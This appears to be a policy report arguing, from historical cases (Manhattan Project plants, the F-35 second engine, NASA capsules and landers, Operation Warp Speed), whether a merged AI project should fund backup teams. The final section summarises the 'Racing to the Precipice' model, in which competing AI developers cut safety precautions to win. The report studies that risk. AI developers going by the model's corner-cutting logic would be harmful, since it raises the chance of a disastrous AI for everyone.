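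Combining the methods also carried a risk. Once K-25 had lost its upper stages, all weapons-grade uranium had to come from the final machines at Y-12. If those had failed, the project would have had no other quick way to finish enriching the uranium, and plutonium would have been its only hope. K-25 employed thousands of people and consumed enormous resources, but from late summer 1943 it could have produced bomb material by itself only if Groves had given it more equipment. By this report's definition, it was then a backup that also did useful work, and no longer a surviving rival.

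Lenfle thinks the methods combined so easily because each produced the same thing, uranium with more uranium-235 in it, and because the plants were otherwise mostly independent. He also stresses that somebody needed authority over the whole project and a view of all its parts. A merged AI project would have that authority, but its teams' work would be harder to combine safely. An atom of uranium-235 is the same whichever plant it came from, but if Team B's system generated training data for Team A's, the two systems could come to share faults.

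### Closing the wartime plants

The chain did not last long after the war. In late August 1945 the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved a plan for closures. Groves shut S-50 on September 9 and put the Alpha machines, which did the first stage of Y-12's work, on standby that month, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan District in Peacetime*. (The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* gives 1946 for S-50, which may refer to a later, formal deactivation.) About 10,000 workers lost their jobs in these cuts.

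The Department of Energy describes both as "marginal operations" that Groves closed to save money and effort. By then K-25 was supplying richer uranium than either could. K-25's output went straight to the Beta machines, which did Y-12's second and final stage and kept improving. According to the Y-12 plant's own history, they were producing uranium-235 at record rates in September 1946, but almost all of them were closed three months later.

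The rival methods had become unnecessary because gaseous diffusion could now produce highly enriched uranium without them. A second diffusion plant, K-27, started up in January 1946, and engineers connected it to the first, K-25, the following month. Operators then raised the enrichment of the final product to 60% and later to more than 93%, according to the Manhattan District history, the wartime organisation's own record. Y-12, the calutron plant, had needed more than 22,000 employees and a vast amount of electricity. Its magnets had taken nearly 15,000 tons of silver, borrowed from the Treasury because copper was short. In December 1946 the operators shut every calutron except 36 in one building and a few pilot machines, the Nuclear Museum reports. From 1959 the 36 made isotopes for medicine and other uses.

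The closure of electromagnetic separation is the clearest case in this history of a front-runner ending a rival, and it came very late. Electromagnetic separation had survived for years while experts ranked gaseous diffusion above it. It closed when a gaseous diffusion plant that was already running could do all the enrichment more cheaply. The war was also over, so there was less reason to pay for speed. These two changes came so close together that it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the closure.

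Closing Y-12 was still a reasonable decision. Buyers can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, so a second enrichment plant has little value as a check once the first one works. Y-12's value as a hedge had fallen too, although events at Hanford, in Washington State, showed in 1946 that a working plant could falter. The plutonium reactors there were wearing out much sooner than their operators had hoped, and in March the Army shut one of the three and cut the power of the others. Uranium from Oak Ridge helped to cover the gap, even though the bomb design that used it was wasteful. The country could absorb the lost plutonium production because uranium and plutonium were separate routes to a weapon. Closing Y-12 left one fewer way to enrich uranium but kept both routes open.

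### The return of the centrifuge

American interest in the centrifuge never quite disappeared. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Army's bomb plants in 1947, paid for a "modest experimental program" at the University of Virginia, where Jesse Beams had pioneered the method. Its officials wrote in a staff paper that they had not given the work priority because they saw no need for much more uranium-235 and the existing diffusion plant was relatively efficient. Meanwhile, groups at German universities were developing their own centrifuges.

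The breakthrough came from the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers first tried horizontal centrifuges, which kept breaking. Then Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, prisoners taken there after the war, improved on Beams's upright design. They balanced the spinning cylinder on the tip of a needle, like a top, which removed most of the friction, and drove it with an electromagnetic field. By the early 1950s they had an efficient and durable machine, according to the Nuclear Museum. After his release, Zippe went to the University of Virginia in the late 1950s and rebuilt it largely from memory, and its simplicity astonished American officials.

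Cancelling the centrifuge in 1942 was almost certainly not a mistake for the war effort. The Soviet solution came years later, and building tens of thousands of machines would have used up materials and skilled workers that the other plants needed. If Groves had kept the team going, it would probably have delivered nothing before August 1945. A small team might have found the needle bearing sooner, but nobody in 1942 could have known that such a simple change would matter so much.

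The neglect after the war is harder to excuse. The commission had a working plant and enough uranium, so its reasons were sound if a second method was useful only as insurance. But the centrifuge might also have made the same product with far less electricity. A rule based only on whether the front-runner will succeed ignores that benefit, because it treats a working but expensive method as a complete success. A small research team would have cost very little compared with a diffusion plant's power bills, so even a modest chance of a better machine could have justified a larger effort.

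The wartime project rejected both thermal diffusion and the centrifuge, and both came back because people outside its control kept working on them. The Navy continued to develop thermal diffusion. Soviet engineers, and the two prisoners who worked for them, solved the centrifuge's problems without American help. If the American project had been the only one in the world, the centrifuge might have remained a failed wartime experiment for much longer. A merged AI project that included most of the world's capable developers would leave fewer outsiders to pursue the methods it abandoned.

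The United States had a second chance to adopt the centrifuge in the 1980s, when the Department of Energy was developing two possible successors to gaseous diffusion. One was an advanced centrifuge, and the department was already building a plant for it in Ohio. The other used lasers tuned to a colour of light that uranium-235 absorbs and uranium-238 does not. The light knocks an electron off the uranium-235 atoms, and an electric field can then pull them out of the uranium vapour. In 1985, with demand for enriched uranium well below earlier forecasts, the department chose the lasers and abandoned the centrifuge plant.

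The department expected laser separation to be cheaper, and the case looked good on paper. But it was comparing a projected cost for lasers with the known difficulties of a machine that engineers had already built in large numbers, and European companies were already selling uranium enriched by centrifuge. This was nearly the opposite of the 1942 decision, when the centrifuge was rejected because its model kept breaking. USEC, which took over the government's enrichment business, ended the laser programme in 1999 before it had produced enriched uranium commercially. That left the country with ageing gaseous diffusion plants, the last of which closed in 2013. The centrifuge became the world's main method of enriching uranium.

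## How tight budgets end second teams

The Army closed most of its wartime enrichment plants only after gaseous diffusion could do their work more cheaply. A tight budget can end a second team much earlier, before anyone knows whether the leading team will succeed. American aerospace programmes provide good evidence of this, because agencies publish many of their contract prices and government auditors review the decisions.

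### How the squeeze works

Suppose the director of the merged AI project has $10 billion a year and gives $6 billion to Team A and $4 billion to Team B. The director pays for Team B now, and its benefit may come under another director or never. But while there is enough money for both teams, nobody has to weigh one against the other.

Then Team A's next training run costs $2 billion more than planned. The director could ask for a bigger budget or let Team A fall behind, but either would mean admitting that the main effort is in trouble, so it is easier to take the $2 billion from Team B.

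Halving Team B's budget cuts its new work by more than half. If $1.5 billion of the budget pays for staff and buildings, the money left for new work falls from $2.5 billion to $0.5 billion, a fifth of what it was. By next year's review, the team is behind schedule, and its estimated total cost has risen because it will have to pay its staff for longer. Both changes help anyone who already wanted to close the team to argue for doing so.

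Team A's overrun also means that it is probably more likely to fail than it seemed, because a team that misjudged its costs may have misjudged other things. By the keep-or-cut rule, this makes Team B more valuable as a hedge at the same time as the director is taking money from it.

The case for cutting the second team is still strong when the budget is fixed. Suppose each team needs $20 billion to finish, and the director has $10 billion a year to spend. If the director splits the money evenly, both teams finish after four years. If Team A gets all of it first, it finishes after two years, and if it fails, Team B can still finish after four. In this case, funding one team at a time is never slower, and it is twice as fast if Team A succeeds.

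That argument assumes that extra money makes Team A proportionally faster and that Team B can wait two years without losing its people. But some tests take a year however much anyone spends on them, and engineers do not usually wait for a project to restart.

### The second engine for the F-35

In 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin's F-35 as its new fighter, powered by Pratt & Whitney's F135 engine. Congress had already told the Pentagon, in the 1996 budget, to develop a second engine. General Electric and Rolls-Royce built the second engine, the F136, and either would fit the F-35 without changes to the airframe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2010).

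The second engine lasted about 15 years, the last few of them against the Pentagon's wishes:

| Budget years | Did the Pentagon ask for money? | Did Congress provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | Yes | Yes |
| 2007–2010 | No | Yes |
| 2011 | No | No |

The first attempt to end the F136 began with pressure on the defense budget as a whole, not with cost overruns on the F135. The Navy and Air Force had both included the F136 in their draft budgets for 2007, but when the defense secretary's office told them to find savings, both offered to cut it. Officials expected to save about $2 billion over eight years and spend it on higher priorities, according to *JSF Alternate Engine Program*, a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

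The official reasons for cancelling the second engine were that the main engine was progressing well and that savings from competition would not cover the high up-front costs. GAO's auditors found both reasons weak. They objected in *Tactical Aircraft* that officials had counted the immediate savings from cancellation but not what competition might save on decades of maintenance. The main engine had also completed only a small part of its ground tests and had never flown. Two earlier studies did not expect competition to make the engines much cheaper to buy, but they had recommended keeping the second engine because they thought competition would bring other benefits.

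Congress refused to cancel the F136 four years in a row. Gertler (2011), in *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, counted about $2.5 billion in funding from Congress through the 2009 budget. Congress was the outside sponsor, in the first section's terms. The engine team continued in full because those who wanted to close it did not have the final say over its money.

By 2010 both sides had estimated the cost of continuing the competition. GAO thought it might cost another $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion, and that the government would break even if competition cut costs by about 10.1% to 12.6% over the life of the programme. At both ends of the range, these figures imply that competition could affect roughly $45 billion of engine spending. If it had saved only 5% of that, the government would have recovered at most half of its extra investment.

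The Pentagon itself projected a cost of $2.9 billion through 2016. GAO thought this projection lacked the precision of a full cost estimate, and that the real figure could be lower if two of the Pentagon's main assumptions changed. But even a modest cost can be hard to defend when the savings are years away. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, defence officials said that relying on one supplier carried little risk and that nobody could guarantee the savings would exceed the cost, though the lack of a guarantee is true of any hedge.

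The engine lost its sponsor's support in 2011. In February the House of Representatives voted to cut about $450 million for it from that year's spending, and the final budget left it out. The Pentagon terminated the programme in April. General Electric and Rolls-Royce continued development with their own money until December 2, 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that point the team had closed by the tests in the first section.

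The cut saved money in the short run, since the Pentagon no longer had to find the $2.9 billion it had projected. No one can know whether it saved money overall, because the two companies never competed for large orders. Opponents of the cut had also warned that a fault in a single engine design could ground the entire fleet. In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded every F-35 after an engine fire, though only for about two weeks.

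The case for cancelling the F136 was stronger in 2011 than in 2006, because the main engine had by then been flying for more than four years. The F136 was therefore less valuable as a hedge, and the remaining reason to fund it was mostly that it might lower prices. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out in 2010 that taking the money for the F136 out of the F-35 programme might force the services to buy fewer aircraft, a loss commanders could count, whereas the savings were only projected in an auditor's model.

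### Why two engine makers survived in the 1980s

Supporters of the F136 often pointed to the previous generation of fighters. In the late 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only engine supplier for the F-15 and F-16, and its engine stalled in flight and wore out too quickly. The Air Force paid General Electric to adapt a bomber engine. In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney for the following year, then made the two companies compete for later orders.

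Both suppliers continued in full. Based on Air Force data from its first four years, the F-16 competition was projected to recover at least as large a percentage as the F136 needed to break even, according to GAO. That is the best evidence that keeping the F136 could have paid off, though it is still a projection. Supporters also claimed that the engines had become more reliable. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the dispute, those who wanted to cancel the F136 replied that military engines normally had a single supplier and that long contracts with one company were the best way to keep them affordable.

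The two cases differ in ways that matter more than the size of the savings. In the 1980s the leading engine had already shown its faults, so the Air Force could see what a second engine was worth while it was paying for one. Adapting an existing engine was also cheaper than developing a new one. And the Air Force wanted the competition, whereas in 2006 it had offered to cancel the second engine. Pratt & Whitney kept its place too, because the Air Force could change each company's share of the orders from year to year without closing either. A project that needs only one finished system cannot divide its purchases like that.

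### NASA's crew capsules

When the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to get its astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA was already paying American companies to develop replacements, but Congress provided much less than the agency asked for. For 2012, NASA requested $850 million and got $406 million. It blamed the shortfall for delaying the first flight with astronauts from 2015 to 2017.

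Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, wanted it to pick one company straight away. He argued that NASA was still trying to support several spacecraft with half the money, which would starve the teams. In June 2012 he and NASA settled on two full awards, which went to Boeing and SpaceX, and a smaller third, which went to Sierra Nevada.

In September 2014 NASA gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion, and dropped Sierra Nevada. The NASA official who made the choice rated Boeing's proposal the strongest of the three. If the budget had allowed only one award, NASA would probably have given it to Boeing.

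SpaceX, which NASA had ranked second to Boeing, carried its first astronauts to the International Space Station in May 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first did so in June 2024. During that flight, some of its thrusters malfunctioned and helium leaked. NASA sent Starliner home empty, and its two astronauts returned on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). They had spent more than nine months on the station.

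Cutting SpaceX in 2014 would have saved NASA up to $2.6 billion on paper, but NASA would have had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft for years longer unless spending the savings on Boeing had made it much faster. That seems unlikely, since many of Starliner's delays came from faulty software, stuck valves and thruster problems rather than a lack of funds.

Both contracts also had fixed prices, which is probably why Boeing's troubles did not endanger SpaceX. Boeing's shareholders have borne its losses on Starliner, which exceed $2 billion. If the contract had reimbursed Boeing's costs, NASA would have had to cover them, and SpaceX's payments would have been an obvious source of money. Team A in a merged AI project would have no shareholders of its own, so its overruns would always come out of the budget it shares with Team B.

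Boeing has been the second team since 2020. In November 2025 NASA cut its committed purchase of Starliner flights from six to four and made the other two optional. In September 2026 it announced plans to exercise both options. An uncrewed Starliner is due to test repairs in December 2026 or January 2027, and Xinhua reports that astronauts are to fly on the next one in 2028. By the report's standard, both teams have continued in full, because Boeing still has its own leadership and design and the resources to finish. But for now SpaceX has the only American capsule that carries astronauts to the station.

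### One lunar lander, then two

In 2020 NASA had three companies designing a spacecraft to land astronauts on the Moon, and it planned to continue with two. It asked Congress for $3.3 billion for the lander programme in 2021. Congress provided $850 million, about a quarter of that. The three bids were for a similar job at very different prices:

| Company | Technical rating | Management rating | Price |
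|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Acceptable | Outstanding | $2.94 billion |
| Blue Origin | Acceptable | Very good | Nearly $6 billion |
| Dynetics | Marginal | Very good | "Significantly higher" than Blue Origin's |

In April 2021, Kathy Lueders, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, chose only SpaceX to build a lunar lander. She wrote in NASA's *Source Selection Statement* (2021) that she still wanted competition, but that the year's budget "did not support even a single" award on the terms the companies had first proposed. SpaceX then rescheduled its payments to fit the budget without lowering its price, which made one lander affordable. This cut is the easiest in this section to defend because the budget still could not cover a second lander.

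NASA's decision to award its lunar lander contract to SpaceX alone is the clearest case of a budget ending a second team. Blue Origin had the same technical rating as SpaceX, and NASA's stated strategy was to keep two companies in competition through the first landings. The losing bidders protested to GAO that NASA should have reopened talks or cancelled the contest once it knew it had too little money. GAO rejected their protests, and a federal court later ruled against Blue Origin. The rules allowed NASA to make "multiple, one, or none" of the awards, so a second team had no protection when money ran short.

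Blue Origin's lander project narrowly survived. In September 2021 NASA divided $146 million among five companies, including Blue Origin and Dynetics, to study later landers. That was far too little to finish one, so Blue Origin was now only a backup. It could afford to wait because its founder, Jeff Bezos, was one of the richest people in the world. A team inside a merged project would have had nobody outside the project to pay its engineers.

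NASA announced a second contest in March 2022, encouraged by some members of Congress, but did not yet know where all the money would come from. Blue Origin won in May 2023 with a price of $3.4 billion. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, gave reliability as the reason: "you have backups". The Space Review's *A lunar lander makeover* points out that the new lander was more capable than the one Blue Origin had offered for nearly $6 billion two years before. The design had also changed from a set of modules from several companies to a single stage that could refuel and fly again.

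On these figures, waiting two years saved NASA about $2.5 billion on the second lander. Part of that amount was shifted to Blue Origin, which said it would put in well over $3.4 billion of its own money. NASA had also paid SpaceX more than $1.1 billion extra to upgrade its lander, Starship, for later missions. The main drawback of the 2021 decision was delay. Blue Origin was not due to land astronauts until 2029, on the third landing, and the programme depended on SpaceX until then.

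By 2025 that dependence had become a problem. A series of failed test flights had delayed Starship, and SpaceX had not shown that it could transfer fuel between two spacecraft in orbit, which Starship needs to reach the Moon. In September a member of NASA's safety advisory panel said that the lander could be years late for a landing then planned for 2027. On October 20 Sean Duffy, the acting head of NASA, said on television that SpaceX was behind schedule and that he was "opening that contract up". He wanted to reach the Moon before China and would use whichever company could get there first.

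NASA asked SpaceX and Blue Origin for plans to speed up their landers by October 29, and invited ideas from other companies. SpaceX replied that it had completed 49 milestones, most of them on time or early, and that Starship was still the fastest way to the Moon. The Space Review's *The (possibly) great lunar lander race* adds that SpaceX had not disclosed how many milestones remained, which makes the figure hard to judge. Duffy could reopen the competition quickly only because NASA had been paying Blue Origin since 2023. If NASA had kept only one supplier, a new company would have had to start designing a lander in 2025.

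Jared Isaacman, who took over NASA in December 2025, kept the same approach and said he would pick whichever lander was ready first. In February 2026 he replaced the planned first landing with a test in Earth orbit in 2027, followed by two landings in 2028 using whatever landers are available, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). Blue Origin, which had been third in line, was now competing for the first landing.

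NASA has kept two landers without a large increase in the cost of either contract. In March 2026 the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reported that SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. It also reported that NASA had committed nearly $7 billion to lander development since 2019 and expected to spend more than $18 billion through 2030. The inspector general credited fixed prices with holding down costs, but both companies were late. Having two teams gives a project some protection if one falls behind, but much less if both struggle with the same task. For example, both landers have to refuel in space, and neither company has long experience of doing that.

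NASA has much more money for landers than it did in 2021, when Lueders made her choice. The White House requested $2.8 billion for 2027, more than three times what Congress provided then. The extra money has let NASA put off choosing a lander for the first landing. It still had not named one in October 2026, when CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that it would wait until tests showed an obvious choice. Fortune's *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off* (2026) reports that astronauts are due to dock with both landers in orbit in the summer of 2027. That date may be optimistic, since jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won’t fly?* said earlier in 2026 that neither lander would be ready before late 2027.

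The orbital tests will probably produce a front-runner, which will make the slower company easier to cut. But NASA also intends to have SpaceX deliver a pressurised rover to the Moon no earlier than the 2032 budget year and Blue Origin deliver a habitat no earlier than 2033, according to *NASA'S Human Landing System*, a presentation by Creech, the manager of the lander programme. If those plans hold, the slower company will still have a cargo to carry after its rival has landed astronauts. Congress has not yet voted any money for those years.

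## Whether a deadline or a rival state protects second teams or ends them

NASA's hurry to reach the Moon before China helped its second lander team, but a hurried director might as easily close such a team and give all its resources to the leading team. Either choice can be sensible, depending largely on whether money can quickly buy more of whatever the project is short of.

### Two effects of urgency

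Urgency makes delay more harmful, which favours trying several routes at once, as in the fighter example. Suppose a merged AI project expects a rival state to finish in 18 months, and each of its own teams needs 12. If Team A fails after a year, Team B can finish on time only if it is already running. In a footnote that Lenfle quotes, Nelson recommended that a project with plenty of time delay development and do more background research first.

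Urgency also draws the scarce input towards whichever route looks closest to done. If six months remain and Team B needs ten, it cannot help win the race, however good its design, so it has no value as a hedge unless finishing late is still worth something. A deadline can therefore protect a second team early on and end it as time runs out.

Suppose the deadline is a year away and Team A has an 80% chance of meeting it with all the project's chips. If the two teams split the chips evenly, Team A's chance falls to 55%, and Team B has a 45% chance even if Team A fails.

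| How the director allocates chips | Team A's chance | Team B's chance | Chance that at least one is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Team A | 80% | None | 80% |
| Half to each | 55% | 45% | 75% |
| All to Team A, and buys more for Team B | 80% | 45% | 89% |

If the director can buy more chips in time, the race is a reason to keep Team B. If not, Team B has to take its chips from Team A, and the race is a reason to close Team B. This suggests the hypothesis that races protect second teams when money can buy more of the scarce input and otherwise end them.

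However, splitting the chips would beat concentrating them if Team A would still have a better than 64% chance with half of them. A fixed supply therefore ends the second team only when the front-runner would gain enough from the extra chips.

### The backup design at Los Alamos

The atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, according to Gosling, but the Allies continued to fear a German bomb until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944. Groves had made his most expensive decisions by then. In October 1942 he said that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both, because "time was more important than money".

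Los Alamos followed much the same policy. Most of its early weapons work went into the *gun* design, which fires one piece of nuclear material at another to start an explosive chain reaction. A small group worked on *implosion*, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of material from all sides. Engineers already knew a lot about guns, but nobody had made an implosion as symmetrical as a bomb required. A third, even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to have during the war.

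Implosion started as a backup, by the tests in the first section. David Hawkins, who wrote the Manhattan District history of the laboratory in 1946, calls it a "standby" whose facilities were an adjunct to the gun's. Its position improved months before anyone knew that the gun was in trouble. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and would need less nuclear material, which could also be less pure. The Department of Energy explains that bombs could therefore be ready earlier. The deadline was thus a reason to invest in the backup.

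On October 28, 1943, the laboratory's governing board decided to strengthen the implosion work, and by the end of the year implosion had the same priority as the gun. Hawkins adds that the change was slower in practice because the engineers had organised their work around the gun. The two programmes also needed the same machine shop, where even a rigid system of priorities did not prevent delays to urgent jobs.

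In March 1944 two guns for a plutonium bomb arrived and passed their field tests, according to the Department of Energy. A budget reviewer that month could reasonably have thought the leading design was sound. The laboratory later gave up on that design, although by then engineers had thoroughly proved that the gun itself worked.

The fault was in the plutonium. Physicists had so far worked with tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. In April they received the first plutonium from a reactor, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often. In a gun, the neutrons this released would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. The cause was plutonium-240, a heavier isotope that builds up as plutonium sits in a reactor. Tests on the cyclotron samples had missed the problem because it appeared only in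 plutonium made in a reactor, as the bomb's would be.

Work on another design had helped physicists to expect this. They had made some of the relevant measurements for a possible uranium hydride bomb, a design that later proved too inefficient for a weapon. The results implied that reactors would turn some of the plutonium into the heavier isotope. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had also warned of the danger. The hydride work was therefore of some use as a check, although it was justified as work on a different bomb.

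On July 17, 1944, the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. They could in principle have removed the unwanted isotope, but nobody could have finished the enormous separation plant this required in time. The plutonium reactors at Hanford were now useless for the war unless implosion worked. But Oppenheimer wrote to Groves the next day that the measurements were new and might be wrong, so for the following month the laboratory should be able to restart the gun work without losing more than a month. No essential people or equipment were to leave permanently during that time.

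Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion in about two weeks. He created two new divisions, one to study the physics of implosion and design the bomb, and the other to develop the explosives. *Chemistry and Metallurgy*, a later part of the same official history, records that the end of work on the plutonium gun freed chemists and physicists, and that the implosion programme readily absorbed them. Recruiters brought more scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge.

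The laboratory probably could not have changed course so quickly without the earlier backup. Implosion already had experienced staff, test sites and a theory of why it might work, and the laboratory had expanded all three since the previous autumn. Hopes for implosion were still so low that summer that another group looked into a third way of setting off plutonium, although that method was unlikely to work.

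Groves also had a fallback in the uranium gun. Uranium splits spontaneously much less often than reactor-made plutonium, so the gun would work with uranium, and one small group finished that design with little trouble. On August 7 Groves told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to expect one uranium bomb by August 1, 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. If implosion had failed, the United States would probably still have had bombs, but very few.

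### How the deadline closed off the alternatives

By early 1945 the same urgency discouraged alternatives. At a Los Alamos conference at the end of February, which Groves attended, the laboratory's leaders settled on a single approach to implosion so that they could test a bomb in July. This approach used *lenses*, blocks of explosive shaped to make the blast converge evenly, and a device to release neutrons at the right moment. The leaders did not accept that this device was feasible until April 27, about two months after committing to it.

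Accounts of the freeze give different dates because it happened in stages. Lenfle says it was "probably" on February 28, while Gosling dates the approval of the implosion design to March. The official history describes a "final freeze" in April, when the shortening schedule forced Los Alamos to abandon its other lines of implosion work.

Money could relieve the shortages behind this decision, but only slowly. Los Alamos badly needed machinists and offered them an extra $100 a month to live in dormitories without their families. It recruited 219 people in November and December 1944, but by January a third of them had left, more than half of these ostensibly because of living conditions. A second drive went better, but the two main shops reached their peak of 446 men only at the end of June, about two weeks before the test and too late for a director who needed parts in March.

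One alternative survived outside Los Alamos. The California Institute of Technology had nearly finished developing rockets for the military, so it had weapons engineers to spare, as well as laboratories, test sites and a purchasing office. In late 1944, Oppenheimer had arranged for these engineers to help, under the code name Camel. When Los Alamos froze its design in April, Camel took on a standby implosion programme. The programme was only a backup, because it depended on the main project for its nuclear physics, but it placed relatively little demand on the overstretched shops at Los Alamos.

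The bomb worked on July 16, four days ahead of the February schedule. Late deliveries of the lens moulds had left less time than planned for final engineering tests, so keeping several designs would almost certainly have delayed the bomb. The freeze also reflected what scientists had learned since the summer from early lens tests, which had been encouraging. Shortages and better evidence both favoured a single design, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

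Germany's defeat did not remove the deadline. Marshall and Groves had agreed in August 1944 that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which made Japan the probable target. A second team that relies on a race for protection may therefore still face a deadline after the rival state is gone. During the race with Germany, Groves could pay for extra plants, including a late one for thermal diffusion. By the spring of 1945 he was short of skilled workers and time.

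### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed to have 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, and each month of delay meant many more deaths.

Officials began with 14 candidates out of more than 100 in development worldwide and planned to narrow them to about eight. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, and his colleague Matthew Hepburn described the plan in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. They wanted two vaccines from each of four *platforms*, or general methods of making a vaccine, in case one platform proved unsafe, ineffective, slow or hard to manufacture. Pairing vaccines on each platform also protected the programme if one company had a problem unrelated to its method.

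The government signed large contracts for six vaccine candidates on three platforms. Messenger RNA vaccines give cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, viral vector vaccines use a harmless virus to deliver such instructions, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself.

| Company | Platform | Main US commitments by August 2020 | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
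| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $2.48 billion | Authorised December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | Authorised February 2021, restricted in 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised, but widely used abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
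| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

These commitments come to about $10.8 billion, including roughly $6.4 billion for the four vaccines that did not finish first. The US economy produced about $400 billion a week in 2020, so those four cost less than 2% of one week's output. Regulators had never approved a messenger RNA vaccine, so relying on that platform alone would have been reckless.

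The money mostly paid for companies to do work in parallel that they would normally have done in sequence. Manufacturers made doses at the government's risk while the trials were still running, which would save months if a trial succeeded but waste the doses if it failed. Funding one company's factory did not usually mean taking another company's. Pfizer took no federal money for development, only an advance order.

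Where companies did have to share a factory, the second team was less secure. A contractor's plant in Baltimore was making both the AstraZeneca and the Johnson & Johnson vaccines when workers mixed up ingredients and ruined up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses. In April 2021 the government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant and moved AstraZeneca's production out. The contamination prompted the move, but AstraZeneca, whose vaccine lacked US authorisation, was the one that had to leave.

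The first success did not shut down the other teams either. Johnson & Johnson won authorisation two months later for a one-dose vaccine. When regulators paused its use in April 2021 to investigate rare blood clots, vaccination could continue with Pfizer's and Moderna's. But by February the government had already ordered 600 million doses from those two companies, enough for 300 million people, which left little need for other vaccines. Novavax started its large US trial only after Pfizer and Moderna had authorisation, when some volunteers could soon get a proven vaccine elsewhere. Manufacturing problems delayed the company further, and by July 2022 most Americans who wanted a vaccine had one.

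Merck, which was working on the fourth platform, dropped both of its vaccine candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. In March it agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Although Merck's own candidates had failed, a rival could still use its factories and staff, as was true of the wartime enrichment plants.

Warp Speed supports the scarce-input hypothesis, but it was not a consolidated project. The companies owned their vaccines and could sell them abroad, as AstraZeneca did on a huge scale, so officials in Washington could not close a team by declining to buy from it. The six vaccines could also be made in separate factories, whereas two AI systems might need the same limited supply of computing power.

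### A model of racing teams

A race can also change how carefully the teams work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. The model gives a reason to merge rival developers, and might seem to give a reason to close second teams as well.

Each of *n* teams has an ability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. That team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures *enmity*. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

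In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose that all of them take the same precautions and one then cuts its own by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

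*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

If *μ*/(*e* × *n*) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e* × *n*). This chance rises with the number of teams (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*). It falls as *μ* rises, because skill then helps a team more, relative to cutting corners.

In another version, every team knows every team's ability. The leader is then only as careful as it can afford to be without letting the runner-up overtake it by taking more risk. Its precautions equal its lead in ability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is the most dangerous kind. With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

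| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everyone knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a version in which each team knows only its own ability. In this version, extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk, because a team takes chances only if its ability is low, and when there are many teams, the winner seldom has low ability. They still concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. Merging could also reduce enmity if it gave the teams common aims.

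In the first version of the model, two teams with *e* at 0.5 are completely safe, and if *e* is zero the number of teams makes no difference, so the model does not show that a merged project should have only one team. A director could reduce the danger by making sure that neither leader gains much from finishing first. Down-selection makes finishing first matter more. If Team B's staff expect to lose their chips and perhaps their jobs when Team A wins, they have a strong reason to cut corners, even though both teams work for the same organisation. A promise that both teams will continue would lower *e* if the staff believed it.

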